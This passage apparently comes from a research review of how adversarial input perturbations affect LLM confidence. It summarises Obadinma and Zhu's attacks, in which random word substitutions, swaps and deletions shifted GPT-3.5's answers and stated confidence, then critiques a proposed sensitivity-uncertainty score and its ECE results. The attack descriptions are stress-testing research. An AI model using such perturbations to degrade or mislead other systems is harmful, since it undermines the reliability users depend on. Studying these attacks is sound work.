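| Random substitutions, swaps and deletions | 42.5% | 17.6 points | 42.0% | 74.0% |

The second attack's effect on GPT-3.5's confidence depended heavily on how the model was asked to report it. Average confidence on the multi-step questions fell from 85.5% to 66.9% when the model had to give a confidence for each step of its reasoning, but only from 96.1% to 95.1% when it gave just an answer and a single confidence number.

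However, an attack can change many of a chatbot's answers while barely changing its average stated confidence. On the questions about misconceptions, the second attack lowered GPT-3.5's average stated confidence only from 94.1% to 93.4%, but it changed 21.6% of the right answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones. A chatbot writes its answer and its confidence as separate pieces of text, so one can change without the other, whereas an image classifier derives both from the same probabilities.

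Some of the changed answers may be reasonable, since deleting or swapping words can change a question's meaning. Obadinma and Zhu found that most of the defences they tried were ineffective or made the problem worse. They designed their attacks to lower confidence, so we can infer little from the results about how easily an attacker could make a chatbot state high confidence in a mistake.

### A proposal to match uncertainty to sensitivity

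Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose that a model should be uncertain wherever small changes to the input would change its output. They define a score for each input:

SUA(x) = S(x) − λ · H(x)

The sensitivity, S, is the average divergence between the model's output probabilities for x and those for slightly altered versions of x, and H is the entropy of the output probabilities for x. A high score means that small changes to the input shift the probabilities a lot even though the model's confidence is high. In one example, a model answers a question about the capital of France with a sensitivity of 0.34 and an entropy of 0.02, so the score is 0.32 with λ = 1. After training with SUA-TR, the sensitivity is 0.11 and the entropy is 0.14, so the score falls to −0.03. A system could decline to answer whenever the score exceeds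 a threshold.

The theoretical case for the score has serious gaps. The main theorem is meant to bound the worst-case risk under any permitted alteration, but its proof replaces the largest divergence with the average one. The average can be smaller than the maximum, so the bound doesn't follow. The theorem also measures risk by the model's own probabilities. For right-or-wrong scoring, that risk is 1 minus the confidence, so a model that is nearly certain of a wrong answer has almost no measured risk.

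A model can also lower its score by becoming less confident without correcting any answers. SUA-TR includes an ordinary loss on the correct answers, which discourages this but doesn't rule out underconfidence.

The paper does include a direct comparison between ordinary and adversarial training of a language model. The adversarial version applies PGD to the vectors that represent the words. The ECE values are:

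| Task | Ordinary training | With temperature scaling | Adversarial training | SUA-TR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.142 | 0.071 | 0.157 | 0.058 |
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 0.109 | 0.056 | 0.128 | 0.041 |
| Topic classification | 0.088 | 0.044 | 0.103 | 0.031 |

Adversarial training raises ECE slightly on all three tasks but improves accuracy on altered inputs by six to eight percentage points. These figures deserve little weight because the account of the experiments omits the names of the language model and the datasets, so nobody could use it to repeat the experiments. ECE also doesn't show whether adversarial training made the model overconfident or underconfident.

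Better figures for these tasks would still leave the question open for models that write long answers. Their confidence could mean the probability of the words they produce, the agreement between several answers to the same question, or a percentage they state. Adversarial training could affect each of these differently, so its effect on a large generative model can't be predicted from the underconfidence of robust image classifiers.
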